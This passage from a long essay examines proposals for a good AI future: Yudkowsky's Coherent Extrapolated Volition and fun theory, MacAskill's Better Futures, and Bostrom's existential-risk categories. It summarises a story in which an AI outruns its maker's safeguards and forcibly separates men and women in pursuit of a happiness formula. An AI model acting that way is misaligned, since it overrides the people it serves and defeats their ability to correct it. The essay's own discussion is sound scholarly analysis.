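Some of Hibbard's other objections are weaker. He accused Yudkowsky of imagining an AI too stupid to distinguish a human being from a drawing of a smile. But an AI might see the difference and still pursue smiles if its training had given it that goal. Hibbard also objected that CEV envisions a final state of human history. Yudkowsky did write of setting an AI irrevocably in motion, but he expected humanity to replace CEV eventually.

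### Whether people's wishes would converge

Hibbard's most lasting criticism was that humanity may have no single collective volition for the AI to find. An extrapolation yields a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and he doubted that one volition would hold across all of them. The reference entry on CEV at LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, lists the possibility that human values won't converge as one of the proposal's two main problems, along with the difficulty of carrying it out.

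Yudkowsky argued that many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, so they should shrink as people know more and think better. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, because opposing groups such as Israelis and Palestinians direct them at each other. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up "like the photons in a laser". Nor would the AI need to work out every detail. Being 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of idealised humanity would agree on some proposition could be enough for it to act.

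If the wishes still did not cohere, Yudkowsky would allow the AI a few more attempts, extrapolating further or taking the steps in a different order. After that, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense, and stop. The later Arbital account allows more room for partial disagreement. If people agree that they don't want a machine to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, a Friendly AI should protect them and take no action on the toppings. An AI that found no agreement even about survival would probably be using a silly definition of what people want.

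These answers make some agreement plausible, at least on survival. They don't show that people would agree on anything good beyond that. Yudkowsky called it a real possibility under CEV that 80% of people would remain selfish after extrapolation and vote to let anyone create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He relied on the Last Judge instead.

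His later, more complicated remedy was for the AI to extrapolate everyone's wishes, then check whether the project's contributors, as extrapolated, would approve the result. If they would not, it would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI would shut down. This gives them a veto, though the 2004 rules had tried to deny them any special say.

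A small minority could also cause trouble, depending on how the AI combines people's wishes. Bostrom had proposed a kind of parliament in which different views bargain, and a randomly chosen member rules if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg pointed out the danger in this. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, a random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 on average to everyone else. That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky conceded the point in 2023, writing that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

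Other writers reject the search for a shared goal. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover, and argues that people instead have the detailed morality of their own cultures. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own programme for AI that helps people flourish, but does not assume that flourishing has one coherent endpoint. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and be motivated to pursue it. They put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade between people of different moral views.

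If these critics are right, a CEV machine would have the authority to prevent disasters and perhaps to cure diseases, but little authority to build anyone's ideal world. This would matter little to people who want Friendly AI as a safeguard, but those who want it as a route to utopia could expect less from it and would therefore lose less by giving up AI.

### Instructions that people may be unable to give

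Even if everyone agreed, the instructions might not make sense to a mind far more intelligent than theirs. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes that a superintelligence will do what people tell it and asks whether they could give it sensible instructions. Since nobody can give examples of options that humans can't conceive of, he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them.

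In his stories, humans who only spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants never study disease, so they are helpless when a plague comes. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters set up farms to breed more anteaters. If the ants permit only actions they can understand, the humans can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal.

In the story closest to CEV, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to establish what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop rapidly. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a meaningful answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council fell back on maximising the ants' pleasure,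 it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

Yudkowsky's "distance" partly answered this problem twenty-one years earlier. A wish to see the future from a relativistic spaceship is about as far from an ant's present mind as a wish can be, so under his original rules the Council could hardly act on it. Stopping the plague is easier to defend, since ants already behave as though they prefer to live. Conitzer's objection is therefore stronger against CEV as a way to create a splendid future than as a way to handle emergencies. The objection also depends on how much humans can learn. Conitzer excludes any enhancement of human minds, whereas Yudkowsky expected people to grow up and take over the decisions themselves.

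Conitzer suggests that aligning such a mind really well may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could also solve every other problem in philosophy. One of those problems is whether moral facts exist. If they do, a superintelligence might discover them, as Yudkowsky hoped in his teens. Conitzer doesn't conclude that people should give up, because computer scientists find useful approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly. He also thinks a long period of reflection might help if humanity can avoid a race.

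*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes avoiding part of the problem by setting a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them, and leaving the rest to people's differing values. Developers can already check an AI's accuracy, but nobody can check what an idealised humanity would want. The floor would also bind the AI where CEV would not. If idealised people approved of some well-meant deception, a CEV machine would carry it out.

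Yudkowsky stopped recommending CEV for the first superintelligence. In 2004 he had planned for one machine to provide both the protection and the path to a better world. In his later Arbital account, a more limited AI first carries out a specific task that removes the immediate danger, and people agree in advance to use a second machine for CEV afterwards. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that CEV was far too complicated to teach an AI on the first try. He thought an AI that accepts correction looked less hopeless, "but still lethally unworkable".

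## Fun theory (2008–2009): what a world worth living in would need

George Orwell complained that nobody could describe a perfect world in which an ordinary person would want to live. The Christian heaven offers gold, precious stones and endless hymns. The Houyhnhnms, the horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, have neither human failings nor passions, and seem glad to die. Orwell wrote that, like most inhabitants of utopias, they are "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss". Yudkowsky went further, claiming that every utopia in philosophy, fiction or religion is to some degree a place where you wouldn't want to live, a line from his essay "Serious Stories" quoted in *How the EthiSizer Almost Broke Story*.

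This was awkward for someone who hoped that a superintelligence would transform the world. In 2004 he had left the content of a good future to humanity's extrapolated wishes and charged his followers money to speculate about it. Between December 2008 and January 2009 he took up the subject himself, calling it fun theory, in a series of essays on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. According to LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, it deals with questions such as how much fun the universe holds and whether people would ever run out of it. He used "eutopia" for a future that is truly good, as opposed to a utopia that merely sounds good.

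### A typical day in a better world

Yudkowsky (2009) condensed the series into advice for novelists and futurists in *31 Laws of Fun*. His first rule is to picture a typical day for someone who has had time to get used to living in the utopia, whereas most utopias describe the moment when someone first hears the good news. A tired, hungry peasant will be delighted to hear that he will never have to work again and that the streets are paved with gold, but two months later he may not be having much fun.

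So the peasant needs something to do. Yudkowsky compared life to a video game, which doesn't always improve when the designers make it easier. He wanted technology to clear away drudgery and leave room for harder and more interesting work. He also thought the work should engage people's bodies and senses, as life on the ancestral savanna did, unlike life in a windowless office.

Even a good kind of puzzle offers little more once someone understands the general method for solving it. People who become smarter therefore use up novelty faster, but they can also take on problems they couldn't have understood before. Yudkowsky concluded that people who live for a very long time should keep getting smarter, fast enough that they don't run out of things to learn but slowly enough that they have time to absorb their new intelligence.

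He also wanted each person's life to keep getting better. This rules out a heaven that is perfect on the first day, since every later day could only equal it. People should know that improvements are coming without knowing what they are, so that each is a pleasant surprise.

Yudkowsky thought people in a good future should do interesting things with their own minds and bodies, or with tools they know how to build, as hunter-gatherers did when they strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes. He thought they should look more formidable than people do today. Many futurists instead imagine that people will increasingly rely on machines they understand less and less.

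He added that life should have lasting consequences, because a series of excellent video games does not make a life story. A commenter replied that players can learn from one virtual experience, discuss it and carry something over to the next. The reply seems right, and it limits the rule to games that have no lasting effect on players.

Yudkowsky observed that an unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than a very skilled lover can give pleasure in thirty minutes, and he wanted to correct that imbalance. Someone who touched a hot stove would still get a blister, but nobody would spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they glanced away for two seconds. He left open whether abolishing pain entirely would be better, though he thought stories could not exist without pain.

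### No gods and no managers

A superintelligence could ruin such a life by helping too much. Yudkowsky wanted people to plan and steer their own futures, so he preferred a few stable rules that apply to everybody over a machine that adjusts individual lives. He had suggested the same in 2004 for CEV's "Nice Place to Live". The designers would put their effort into choosing good rules at the start.

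Most people also dislike being overshadowed. In C. S. Lewis's Narnia a divine lion outranks every human hero, and in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels vastly intelligent machines run a society of comfortable humans. Yudkowsky thought such beings take away people's status as the main characters of their own lives. A designer could alter people so that they no longer mind being unnecessary, or could keep such beings out of human society. He favoured the second option because changing minds is harder and morally riskier than changing the world around them, and he expected that a powerful AI could be built that was neither conscious nor meddlesome.

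Ordinary human competition causes a milder form of the same trouble. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where a person had a fair chance of being the best at something and had some influence over group decisions. People now compare themselves with six billion others and see the richest and prettiest of them on television every day.

More choice does not always help either. Yudkowsky thought that having a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who never uses it. A society that offers everyone perfectly realistic virtual worlds or extremely addictive drugs forces them to resist temptation for the rest of their lives without a single lapse. But he thought that people strong enough to harm themselves without outside help may deserve to be left alone. His compromise was to put dangerous options behind locks, with harder locks for more dangerous options,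 so that anyone who gets through knows what they are doing.

Some of this vision does not require superintelligence. Even if AI were halted, people could arrange more demanding work, smaller communities and tools they understand. Other parts, such as ending ageing, repairing crippling injuries and letting minds keep growing, need technology that nobody had in 2009. Medicine might achieve some of them without AI, but more slowly. Giving up superintelligence would therefore deprive people of any part of Yudkowsky's good life that they could not get by other means, which he surely thought was a great deal because it included staying alive.

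### A happy ending that goes wrong

In his short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (January 2009), Yudkowsky imagined an AI that follows several of these rules and still does something monstrous. Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes in a stone cell with a younger body and a fingertip he had lost years ago. An impossibly beautiful woman is crying in the corner. A withered figure appears and tells him what happened.

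The figure is an AI whose maker wanted people to be happy. He knew the old tales about careless wishes, so he added 107 precautions. The AI never wants to lie, to arrange people's lives for them or to tamper with their minds. It grew to full power in about three hours, sooner than he expected. It then concluded that men and women cannot make one another as happy as possible unless their minds are altered, which it doesn't want to do. So it moved all the men to Mars and all the women far away, and created new companions for both. It made the beautiful woman for Grass. She is conscious and five minutes old, and she doesn't want to be involved.

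The AI has also ended ageing, made bodies that heal themselves and prevented lethal violence. It has left the men without industry so that they will have to rebuild science and technology themselves. Grass protests, and the AI replies that it could have predicted every word. It knows exactly what people would have asked for if they had foreseen the result, but nobody programmed it to care.

CEV was supposed to supply that missing concern. The AI in the story can work out what people would want, as CEV requires, but it acts on a formula for happiness instead. One of its maker's precautions shuts it down once 90% of humanity wants it dead, but this doesn't help either. The figure has already reached 89.8%, and when the AI vanishes a moment later, the men are still on Mars.

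Some readers didn't find this so bad, and one thought the quest to reunite the two halves of humanity would give the men a noble purpose. In a later rerun of *Failed Utopia #4-2*, readers discussed the story as a picture of Friendly AI gone almost right. One objected that Grass mentions no female colleagues, rivals or teammates, so women appear only as objects of romance and sex. The AI makes a similar mistake by improving one kind of relationship between men and women and destroying all the others, including the one between Grass and his daughter.

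A calculation that includes only success and extinction leaves out this outcome. Nobody in the story dies or will grow old, but survival is a poor test of whether the builders succeeded. Someone who thinks mainly about deaths might even prefer this outcome to a world without superintelligence, while anyone who values families and the freedom to refuse probably would not.

### Why a better world might be frightening

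Yudkowsky suspected that utopias are dull partly because their authors want to reassure people. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he imagined bringing Benjamin Franklin into the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but much of what he saw would amaze, disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky expected any really good future to affect people today in the same way, because it would be better than what they are used to.

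Yudkowsky assumed here that the modern world is better than Franklin's. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* asked how anyone knows, and suggested that Franklin might be horrified because some modern things are horrifying and he reasoned better about morality than we do. Another commenter answered that basic values have hardly changed since the Enlightenment, and that Franklin would be shocked only by things that are really bad, such as nuclear weapons, or by the end of old taboos, such as the one against gay marriage. A third pointed out that the people who upheld those taboos probably counted them among their basic values.

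The doubt is weaker about some changes than others. Franklin could approve of modern medicine by his own standards, because he too wanted children to live. The claim that we have improved in matters of sex, religion and manners rests mostly on the standards that prevailed. A future without disease would therefore be easy to recommend to people today. It would be harder to recommend one with a different morality, and its inhabitants would approve of it whether or not it was an improvement.

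Yudkowsky tested the idea by inventing a fictional world in which he would feel out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. For instance, he got rid of textbooks and made it rude to discuss science in public, just as it is rude to reveal the ending of a film. To his surprise, he began to like the place. He wondered whether textbooks really do take the fun out of science. He also wondered whether his earlier proposals had been so sober and safe because he wrote them for people who live in constant danger of death.

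He might have learned something about science from this, or he might just have grown fond of a world he had spent a long time imagining. He was aware of the risk, and wrote that most possible changes make things worse and that "I shock you therefore I'm right" is an annoying fallacy.

*Building Weirdtopia* (2009) turns the experiment into an exercise. Yudkowsky noticed that utopias and dystopias both confirm what their authors already believed, so he asked readers to invent a third kind of world, a "weirdtopia", that is arguably better than the utopia but strange. His worked example concerns science:

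- In the utopia, every child over nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics, and the public treats great scientists like rock stars.
- In the dystopia, people consider science boring and possibly treasonous.
- In the weirdtopia, people keep science secret so as not to spoil the surprise, and everyone makes revolutionary discoveries for themselves without being able to compare notes.

For other subjects he supplied only the utopia and the dystopia. In one of his dystopias for the human mind, a badly designed AI kills everyone and turns the universe into paperclips. In another, a government has "banned everything again", and people still get Alzheimer's disease for lack of stem-cell research. He thus listed prohibition alongside extinction as a way for the future to fail. This is weak evidence of his views on halting AI, because he was writing playfully, had stem cells in mind rather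 than AI, and said the examples reflected the opinions he held before he tried the exercise.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also tried to explain in 2021 why descriptions of utopia go badly. He wrote that they tend to sound dull because nothing goes wrong, uniform because an author can describe only so many ways of life, and alien because they lack much of what readers love about the present. He blamed the description more than the future. People might reach a very good world through gradual changes that they welcome one at a time, even though a summary of the result would put them off today.

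The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also in 2021, distinguished concrete utopias from sublime ones. A concrete utopia is close to ordinary life with its problems removed, so it is easy to picture but can seem small. A sublime one is far better than anything people know, so they struggle to imagine it or care about it. He suggested starting from the best moments of actual lives as a hint of how good life could be. Both replies explain why a good future might sound bad, but neither helps people distinguish it from a bad future that sounds bad. How much people stand to gain depends on which of the two they would get.

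### Why Yudkowsky wrote about fun, and why he warned against it

On 2 January 2009, partway through the series, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for writing it.

The first was motivation. If every picture of the future looks like a terrible place to live, people may lose the will to create it. Leon Kass and other members of President Bush's Council on Bioethics were arguing that much longer lives would be bad, and Yudkowsky wanted to answer them with an example of a long life worth having as well as a criticism of their reasoning. He also worried about the futures his allies described. The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined superintelligences keeping humans as pets, which Yudkowsky said didn't sound quite utopian. He wrote that if the future was a worthwhile project but nobody felt any enthusiasm for it, it would turn out worse because people had failed to take part.

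His second reason concerned religious believers, who sometimes defend God by saying that a world without suffering would leave no room for courage or self-reliance. Someone who can describe a world that is more pleasant and better for self-reliance can answer that the present one doesn't look like the work of a benevolent designer.

The third reason concerned AI directly. Yudkowsky found that people who imagine a "nonhuman future" remove a few obviously human tastes, such as a liking for peanut butter, but still picture minds that enjoy beauty, take pride in their work and get bored. They see no need for Friendly AI because they expect the universe to be full of valuable things whatever anyone builds. He hoped that spelling out how many separate things make a life worthwhile would convince them that a machine with randomly chosen goals would produce none of those things.

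The first reason is the most direct evidence from these years that he wanted a vision of the future to move people to act, but it is less clear what he wanted them to do. His immediate example was cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He had written in an earlier essay, *You Only Live Twice*, that signing up for cryonics shows at least a little hope in the future and that refusing shows the loss of it. A person can have that hope without wanting anyone to build a superintelligence soon.

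The third reason gives people grounds for caution about AI by listing the same goods that make the future attractive.

Yudkowsky also thought that imagining a better world could do harm. *31 Laws of Fun* ends with what he called a "dire warning" that vividly imagining a much better world "may suck out your soul like an emotional vacuum cleaner". He had explained the danger ten days earlier in "Seduced by Imagination". People can't live in the future they imagine, so those who spend much time imagining it may lose interest in their actual lives. The temptation is strongest just after a painful blow, when they most need hope. People who imagine the future in detail also ignore how little anyone knows about it. He advised people to think vaguely about the future's hopes and specifically about the past's horrors, and to spend most of their time in the present.

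He therefore wanted to give people just enough hope to keep going. He asked readers whether they now felt that, if people could really build and shape an AI, the result would be worth staying alive to see. This conditional appeal was milder than Bostrom's imaginary letter from a blissful future.

One reader had assumed that everyone would die in some catastrophe, probably climate change, and became much happier on learning that there was at least one good future. Another wrote that the idea of aligned AI had given focus to a life of idle hobbies. A third reported that Yudkowsky's fictional world had contributed to suicidal thoughts and advised him not to publish more of it. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that he was right about both the power and the danger of such visions.

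In January 2009, a commenter raised a more theoretical objection, arguing that ordinary people would gain only a limited amount from a good singularity. Most of what they want and lack is fairly simple, including health, better jobs, better relationships and an end to ageing. A future with all this would resemble Banks's Culture and differ from the present world by only a small amount of information. Anything beyond it would require wishes more detailed than a human brain can hold, and people would have to fill in the details at random. The commenter thought only those with an unlimited desire to understand reality had an unlimited amount to gain, so everyone else's apathy made sense.

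Another commenter replied with an analogy to pi. A short formula determines pi's ten-thousandth digit, even though nobody could work that digit out in their head. In the same way, a person's present values might determine what they would want in situations they can't yet imagine. The first commenter agreed this was possible but doubted that human values are so stable, since small differences in mood at the start might lead a person to very different wishes later.

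Both were measuring how precisely people's wishes specify the future, not how much those wishes are worth. "Nobody gets ill" is a short wish, but granting it would be worth an enormous amount. Still, the commenter may be right about most people. If health, security and a long life are nearly all they want, the benefit is large but limited, and they would lose less by forgoing superintelligence, especially if ordinary medicine can provide much of the same.

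### How one missing value could ruin a future

Three days after he finished the series, Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it descend from human values reliably and in detail. This did not require the future to resemble the present, and he expected that, if things go well, it will contain strange beings with pleasures and projects he could not begin to understand. But he thought such a future will come about only if something that values it is working to bring it about.

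Yudkowsky supported the claim by removing one value at a time. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that instead lacks only the wish for its feelings to be about something real would feel that it had made great discoveries, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, when it had done none of this. In the third case, a machine makes real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He wasn't sure that such a machine is possible. He considered the result close to worthless in each case, even though most human values survive.

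A superintelligence that wanted only the feeling of discovery would have no reason to start wanting real discoveries, even if it noticed the mistake.

Yudkowsky argued that not every intelligent being would need boredom, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. An efficient machine would try alternatives until further searching was no longer useful, then repeat the best one it had found, like a diner who tries twenty restaurants and then always eats the same dish at the best of them. Humans happened to evolve a liking for novelty that continues even after novelty stops being useful.

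Yudkowsky thought that minds other than human ones could have such values. In the comments below the essay, he gave an evolved alien species a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of a human sort of boredom, and a low chance of a sense of humour. For a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, he rated the chance of pleasure and pain as medium and the other two as low. Hanson wrote that he had read all the arguments and still disagreed, and asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values at all. Yudkowsky answered that people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them, so the path is bound to look fortunate to them.

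Another commenter doubted that a paperclip maximiser could be dull if it mastered nanotechnology, space travel and the dismantling of planets. Its engineering might fascinate a human visitor, but there would be no visitors, and the machine would take no interest in its work beyond the number of paperclips.

How much damage slightly wrong values do depends largely on how the machine uses them. A reviewer of Katja Grace's essay *But exactly how complex and fragile* pointed out that a slightly wrong description of a good future may be worthless when a powerful maximiser carries it out, but this doesn't show that slightly wrong values are worthless in every setting. Human parents pass on their values imperfectly and their grandchildren still lead decent lives, perhaps because no grandchild has the power to remake the world to fit a formula. An AI that accepts correction, or that has to share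 power with others, might likewise do much less damage with the same error.

Carlsmith has pointed out that the argument also applies between people. If two people's considered values differ slightly, a future that a superintelligence optimises intensely for one of them may be worth little to the other. If values are as fragile as Yudkowsky believed, the doubts about whether everyone's wishes would converge under CEV become more serious, because even a small remaining disagreement could deprive some people of nearly everything they care about.

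*Value is Fragile* also marks a change in Yudkowsky's position. In 2000 he had thought that even a superintelligence that exterminated humanity might be a worthy successor. By 2009 he no longer expected a careless project to produce a worthy successor. He wrote that he "once believed" the science fiction stories he had read as a child, in which enlightened heroes embrace every sort of alien mind.

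This change raises the value of success, since nobody else is likely to produce a good future if humanity fails to. It also makes failure worse, which matters more in deciding whether to wait. Suppose again that a pause would raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%, and let success be worth 100. If a careless machine would still create a civilisation worth 60, then building now is worth 80 on average and waiting is worth 92, before subtracting any loss from the delay. Waiting is better only if the delay loses less than about 13% of that value. If the careless machine's future is worth 0, the limit is 37.5%, as before, so believing that value is fragile nearly triples the acceptable loss from a delay for safety.

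The fragility of value has less bearing on giving up superintelligence for good. Yudkowsky wrote that people cannot "let go of the steering wheel" and still end up with anything of value. But in a world without superintelligence, people are still steering, however badly, and their lives still contain friendship, discovery and boredom. Fragility is therefore no reason to call that world worthless. Rejecting it requires the further belief that something much better is available, or that someone will build superintelligence anyway.

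### Why surviving might not be enough

Yudkowsky was mostly worried about machines with the wrong goals. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025), a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, extends the argument to futures in which no such machine takes over. He splits the value of the future into two parts. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss this century, such as extinction or an AI takeover. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if humanity avoids such a loss, as a fraction of the best it could feasibly achieve. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the future.

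He estimates survival at close to 80% and flourishing at close to 10%. On those figures, removing every threat to survival would raise the expected value of the future from 8% to 10% of the best feasible one, a gain of two percentage points. Perfecting the futures in which people survive would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk to survival. Making a good future better may be much harder than preventing a disaster, so he doesn't conclude that people should stop working on survival.

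The argument depends on the 10%, which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend in the second essay of the series, *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future a eutopia if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50%. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Wars have stopped, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. They argue that this future, though most people would be content with it, could still miss most of the achievable value.

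History gives them one reason. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the same is true now, and give the example of tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery every year. Future people could make equally serious mistakes in a world that everyone approves of:

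- They might own digital minds as people now own software. Or they might give them the vote and soon find themselves outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values matter in particular.
- They might fill the world with beings in constant bliss who have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. If bliss is all that matters, they might make the opposite mistake and spend their resources on rich, striving lives.
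- They might settle one solar system when they could have settled a galaxy, and so have a billionth of the good lives they could have had. From some environmentalist points of view, settling the galaxy would itself be the catastrophe.

In many of these cases no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, which would explain how one flaw could do so much damage. If a future scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, the average would be 0.78, but the product would be only 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would lift the product to about 0.64.

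They also consider the case where each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score stays at 0.5 however many factors there are, but the expected product halves with each new one. With five factors, it is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others reaches 0.034, while one in the top thousandth reaches about 0.48. If the world works like this, the first future has about 7% of the value of the second.

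The result depends on multiplying the factors. If they are added instead, the future with one terrible score keeps 78% of its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication with the example of a person who has everything good in life but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life than to the best. That is plausible, but multiplying by 0.03 wrongly implies that such a person has lost 97% of what makes life good.

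The choice of factors also matters. One reader noted that with hundreds of them, the average future would be worth less than a billionth of a billionth of the best, so work on flourishing would far outweigh all other work even if it almost never succeeded. The same reader objected that factors between 0 and 1 can never represent a future that is worse than nothing, such as one where people spread suffering wildlife across the universe.

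A more general argument doesn't rely on the multiplication. On some moral views, twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good, without limit. Then a civilisation that uses 1% of the resources within its reach can achieve at most about 1% of the possible value, and only if it uses them in exactly the right way. Other views cap value, which could make a near-best future easier to reach, but Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are still hard to satisfy.

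They admit that this has an uncomfortable implication. If some wonderful future has less than half the value of a eutopia, then a coin toss between eutopia and extinction is better, as they define value, than the certainty of that wonderful future. They don't find this obvious, and they add that taking such a gamble might be wrong even if its expected value is higher, because it would impose an enormous risk on other people. Many readers will take the implication as a reason to reject this way of measuring value.

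In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also cautioned that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren. Our own world with all its pain removed might score no higher, yet it would still be full of good lives. So when Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a future has lost nearly all its value, they may mean one that almost anybody alive today would be overjoyed to have, whereas Yudkowsky, in *Value is Fragile*, meant one with nothing left to care about.

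They suggest that people overestimate how close such a future comes to the best possible one. We imagine that life would be nearly perfect if we had one more thing, but once we get it, we want something else. A society that reached common-sense utopia might likewise start to want something better, or its people might alter their preferences until a mediocre world satisfied them completely.

If MacAskill is right, the best futures are worth even more than Yudkowsky suggests in his essays, but building an aligned superintelligence is not enough to reach them. A machine that obeys its makers could deliver common-sense utopia and still miss most of the possible value. On these figures, a permanent ban would look like a terrible loss, but haste would gain little if people used the machine badly. In the last essay of the series, MacAskill includes slowing the "intelligence explosion" among the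 ways to keep humanity's options open.

He also refuses to describe an ideal future, and thinks that committing to one now would be a great mistake. He aims instead for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful thought. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that the vision of a good society shared by humans and trillions of AIs is "just a void", and that as a moral philosopher he has no clue what it would look like.

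## Bostrom's case that a lost future is a catastrophe (2002–2014)

Yudkowsky's essays on fun describe a future that people might want. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, put the permanent loss of such a future in the same category as human extinction. Most people would call it a missed opportunity, not a disaster. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's classification needs a much better reason to give up a powerful technology.

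### How a definition turns abstaining into a loss

Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal loss that its owner can endure, while a fatal crash is "terminal". A life sentence in prison is also terminal, because it leaves the prisoner with hardly any chance of the life he hoped for. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with a terminal outcome, one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

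The second half of the definition allows for a catastrophe that kills nobody. Bostrom distinguished four kinds, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending not with a bang but a whimper:

- A *bang* is a fairly sudden extinction, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- In a *crunch*, people live on but can never become "posthuman", his word for beings whom technology has given much longer lives and much greater powers of mind and body.
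- In a *shriek*, a posthuman society arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because one uploaded mind takes over and keeps everybody else out.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things that people value.

If giving up superintelligence forever belongs anywhere on Bostrom's list, it is a crunch. It fits better under the crunch in which a misguided world government or some other static society ends technological progress than under "technological arrest", Bostrom's term for the possibility that becoming posthuman is too difficult. He imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement taking over the world and using surveillance or mind control to make its rule permanent.

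Later in the paper he used "technological arrest" more broadly. He didn't want people to blame technology for the new dangers, and pointed out that failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster because of "the way we have defined existential risks". Without technology, there was therefore no chance of avoiding disaster. The reasoning is valid, but it can persuade only people who already regard an unenhanced human future as a disaster.

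In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced the crunch with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A mature civilisation has close to the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. One of his examples of stagnation was a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He considered stagnation about as serious as extinction because a mature civilisation could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

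A permanent ban on superintelligence would probably count as stagnation, because Bostrom's description of technological maturity included the ability to build superintelligent minds. But he explained in a footnote that a mature civilisation only has to be able to develop such things quickly and easily, and doesn't have to use them. People who had learned how to build a safe superintelligence but chose not to build it would not be stagnating. If they lived far worse as a result, they might belong in another of his classes, "flawed realization", which covers civilisations that waste their mature technology. Joy's relinquishment would not qualify for this exception, since he wanted to limit the pursuit of the knowledge itself.

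Bostrom also conceded in 2013 that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition and could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. A permanent ban might therefore fit his definition and still be the right choice, for instance if the only alternative were extinction.

His rule of thumb for action, "maxipok", is less flexible. It is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Neither extinction nor permanent stagnation is an OK outcome, so the rule scores them equally. The first section's calculation gave extinction a value of 0 and a world without superintelligence a value of 1. Under maxipok, both are worth 0 if that world counts as stagnant. A project with a 1% chance of success and a 99% chance of killing everyone would then be better than a ban certain to last for ever.

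Bostrom did not draw this conclusion, and he denied that maxipok always holds. But the example is a good reason to keep comparing a peaceful world of mortal humans with an empty one, even if we put both in the same class.

A critic at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" and objected that he treats risk as a threat. This criticism is hard to accept because Bostrom, in his category of "crunches", counts it as a disaster if people stay as they are, which is a strongly transhumanist view.

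### What a second of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to quantify the lost future. He began by observing that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms" while an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people. He then estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own.

For his higher estimate, he assumed that people would exist as software. A civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could get about 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. For the lower estimate, he assumed that ten billion biological humans could live around an average star.

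| | People as software | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
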